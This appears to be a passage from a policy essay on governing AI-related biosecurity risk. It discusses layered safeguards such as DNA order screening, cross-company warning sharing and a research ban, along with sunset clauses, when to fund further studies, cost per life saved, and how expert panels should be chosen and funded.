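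| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use and sharing of warning signs |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, identifying who was responsible and rapid response to outbreaks |

Different policies may work against different attackers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's finding that limits on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources, but a state could get round them. A state might be deterred if it expected its victims to identify it and contain the outbreak quickly. Better outbreak response would also help against natural epidemics, so it would be useful even if forecasts of AI-assisted attacks are far too high.

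An order from one DNA supplier or a question to one chatbot may look innocent even when the same person's activity across several companies forms a worrying pattern. No single company could see that pattern, so RAND wants a shared system for exchanging warnings. Such a system would also collect information about innocent scientists, many of whom use several suppliers and models for ordinary reasons. These scientists would need protections similar to those for people on a shared exclusion list.

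Adding layers brings diminishing returns. Suppose that each of nine measures independently stops 20 per cent of the attacks that get past the others. Together they would stop about 87 per cent, but the first would stop 20 of every 100 attacks and the ninth only about three. If the two cost the same, the ninth would have an action threshold about six times as high. RAND argues convincingly that no single safeguard is enough, but this does not show that all nine are worthwhile. Officials should start with the measures that remove the most risk for their cost, then recalculate before adding each one.

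Work on safeguards may have to begin before the danger is clear. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds in AI and biology had not yet been crossed, but RAND warns that some safeguards will take years to build and test. RAND also finds that several would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone. This favours starting early on the slow and inexpensive parts, such as agreeing technical standards with other countries, and leaving the most burdensome restrictions until a trigger is met.

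### Rules that expire unless renewed

A law can include a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the earlier five-year example, the best choice was to adopt a package immediately and review it after a year. A promise to review a rule is weaker than an expiry date, because the rule stays in force if nobody reviews it. An expiry date would have forced NIH to decide whether to continue its 2025 suspensions.

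Sunset clauses can fail in two ways. Legislators may renew a rule out of habit. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators wider powers to obtain business records, which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended these powers repeatedly, and they did not lapse until March 2020. Legislators may also let a useful law lapse through neglect or because of an unrelated dispute. In September 2023, Congress let parts of the US law on pandemic preparedness expire.

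Where a sunset clause is most useful depends on whether it would be worse to let a needed policy lapse or to renew an unnecessary one. In the comparison of screening and the ban, at the median forecast, an accidental one-year lapse in screening would cost $800 million, while renewing the ban needlessly for a year would cost $3.2 billion. An expiry date is therefore more valuable for the ban than for screening. An expiry date would be a poor choice for controls on the most sensitive data, because anything scientists published during even a short lapse would stay public. For those controls, a fixed date for an independent review would be safer.

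A sunset clause is also more useful if the law specifies what evidence would justify renewal. Without that, supporters can cite a year without an epidemic as proof that the rule worked, while opponents cite the same year as proof that it was unnecessary.

### Paying for the study that could change the decision

Governments often fund research because a subject is important, without asking whether any plausible result would change what they do. Forecasts let them check this before they fund a study. In the second round of the outbreak survey, forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.7 per cent if a quarter of beginners with AI succeeded in a repeat of the Active Site trial, and at 1.3 per cent if half did. With screening in place, the threshold for adding the ban is 1.2 per cent, so only the second result would justify it, but forecasters expected about 7 per cent of beginners to succeed.

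Another trial of beginners is thus unlikely to change the decision about the ban, or the decision about screening, which is worthwhile at a much lower risk. It could still be valuable for decisions with a threshold in between, such as the earlier package of safeguards, which was worthwhile above 0.2 per cent. For the ban, officials might learn more from a study of how much useful research it would stop. At the median forecast, the ban would be worth adding to screening only if its cost fell from $5 billion to below $1.26 billion a year.

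A study may also fail to settle a dispute, as happened with Gryphon Scientific's assessment of gain-of-function research. Before funding a study, a government could ask the main advocates on each side what findings would change their minds. If neither side can name any, the money would be better spent on something else.

The missing study for AI and biology may be an expert elicitation. Anterola and colleagues want one that covers the whole path to an attack, gives a probability for each stage, starts from a clear baseline without AI and is accepted by several companies. They find that no published study in biology meets all four conditions. Mouton and colleagues at RAND included a baseline in their experiment but rated plans as a whole. Anthropic's trials covered more of the path, but outsiders cannot repeat them. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem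 in connection with the European Union's AI Act.

Researchers can correct estimates of cyberattacks against records of real incidents, but biology has no comparable record. Officials should therefore be wary of funding one panel after another in the hope that the uncertainty will disappear.

### What a panel cannot decide

A panel can estimate how many lives a measure would save and how much research it would stop, but not how many lives a discovery is worth.

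| Measure and yearly risk | Expected lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Screening at 0.3 per cent | 90 | $1.1 million |
| Ban at 0.3 per cent | 180 | $28 million |
| Ban at 1 per cent | 600 | $8.3 million |

At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, screening is clearly worthwhile, while the ban is far too expensive at the median forecast and just worthwhile at the higher one. Someone who values a life at $28 million could support the ban without disputing any of the experts' estimates. Virologists have no special authority on how much a life is worth. But if officials simply ask a panel whether to ban something, its members will have to make that judgment anyway, and readers will not know how much of the advice is based on it and how much on science.

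Choosing which harms to count is also a political decision. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The outbreak survey's threshold was 100,000 deaths, and RAND's strategy concentrated on events ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. An estimate of one harm cannot justify a rule about another without further work. Officials need to choose the harm they want to prevent before they ask experts how likely it is.

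The burdens and benefits of a policy fall on different people. Under vetted access, for example, everyone would share the protection from an epidemic, but independent scientists and small laboratories would bear more of the burden than large universities. A government might reasonably accept a slightly less efficient measure to avoid this imbalance, or pay for the excluded researchers to use a shared platform. Experts can estimate how many people each choice would exclude, but elected officials should decide whether the exclusion is fair and answer for the decision.

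Whoever appoints the panel can influence the result without changing anyone's answers. In the five-expert example, the case for the ban depended on one person, so an official who knew the candidates' views could have determined the policy by deciding who served on the panel.

Bloomfield and colleagues want their data rules enforced by a neutral body that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. Neutrality is also sensible for an expert panel, but it is hard to find in a small field. Five of the nine researchers behind the data proposal disclose support from Open Philanthropy, either directly or through its gifts to RAND. The foundation also funds other work on biosecurity. The researchers state that no funder had a role in the research, and the funding does not make their argument wrong. Still, a panel whose members all depended on one funder would be less independent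 than its size suggested.

A government could let supporters and opponents of restrictions each nominate some of the experts, and have an independent body choose the rest. It should publish the experts' funding. It should also set the threshold for each measure before anyone knows the experts' estimates.
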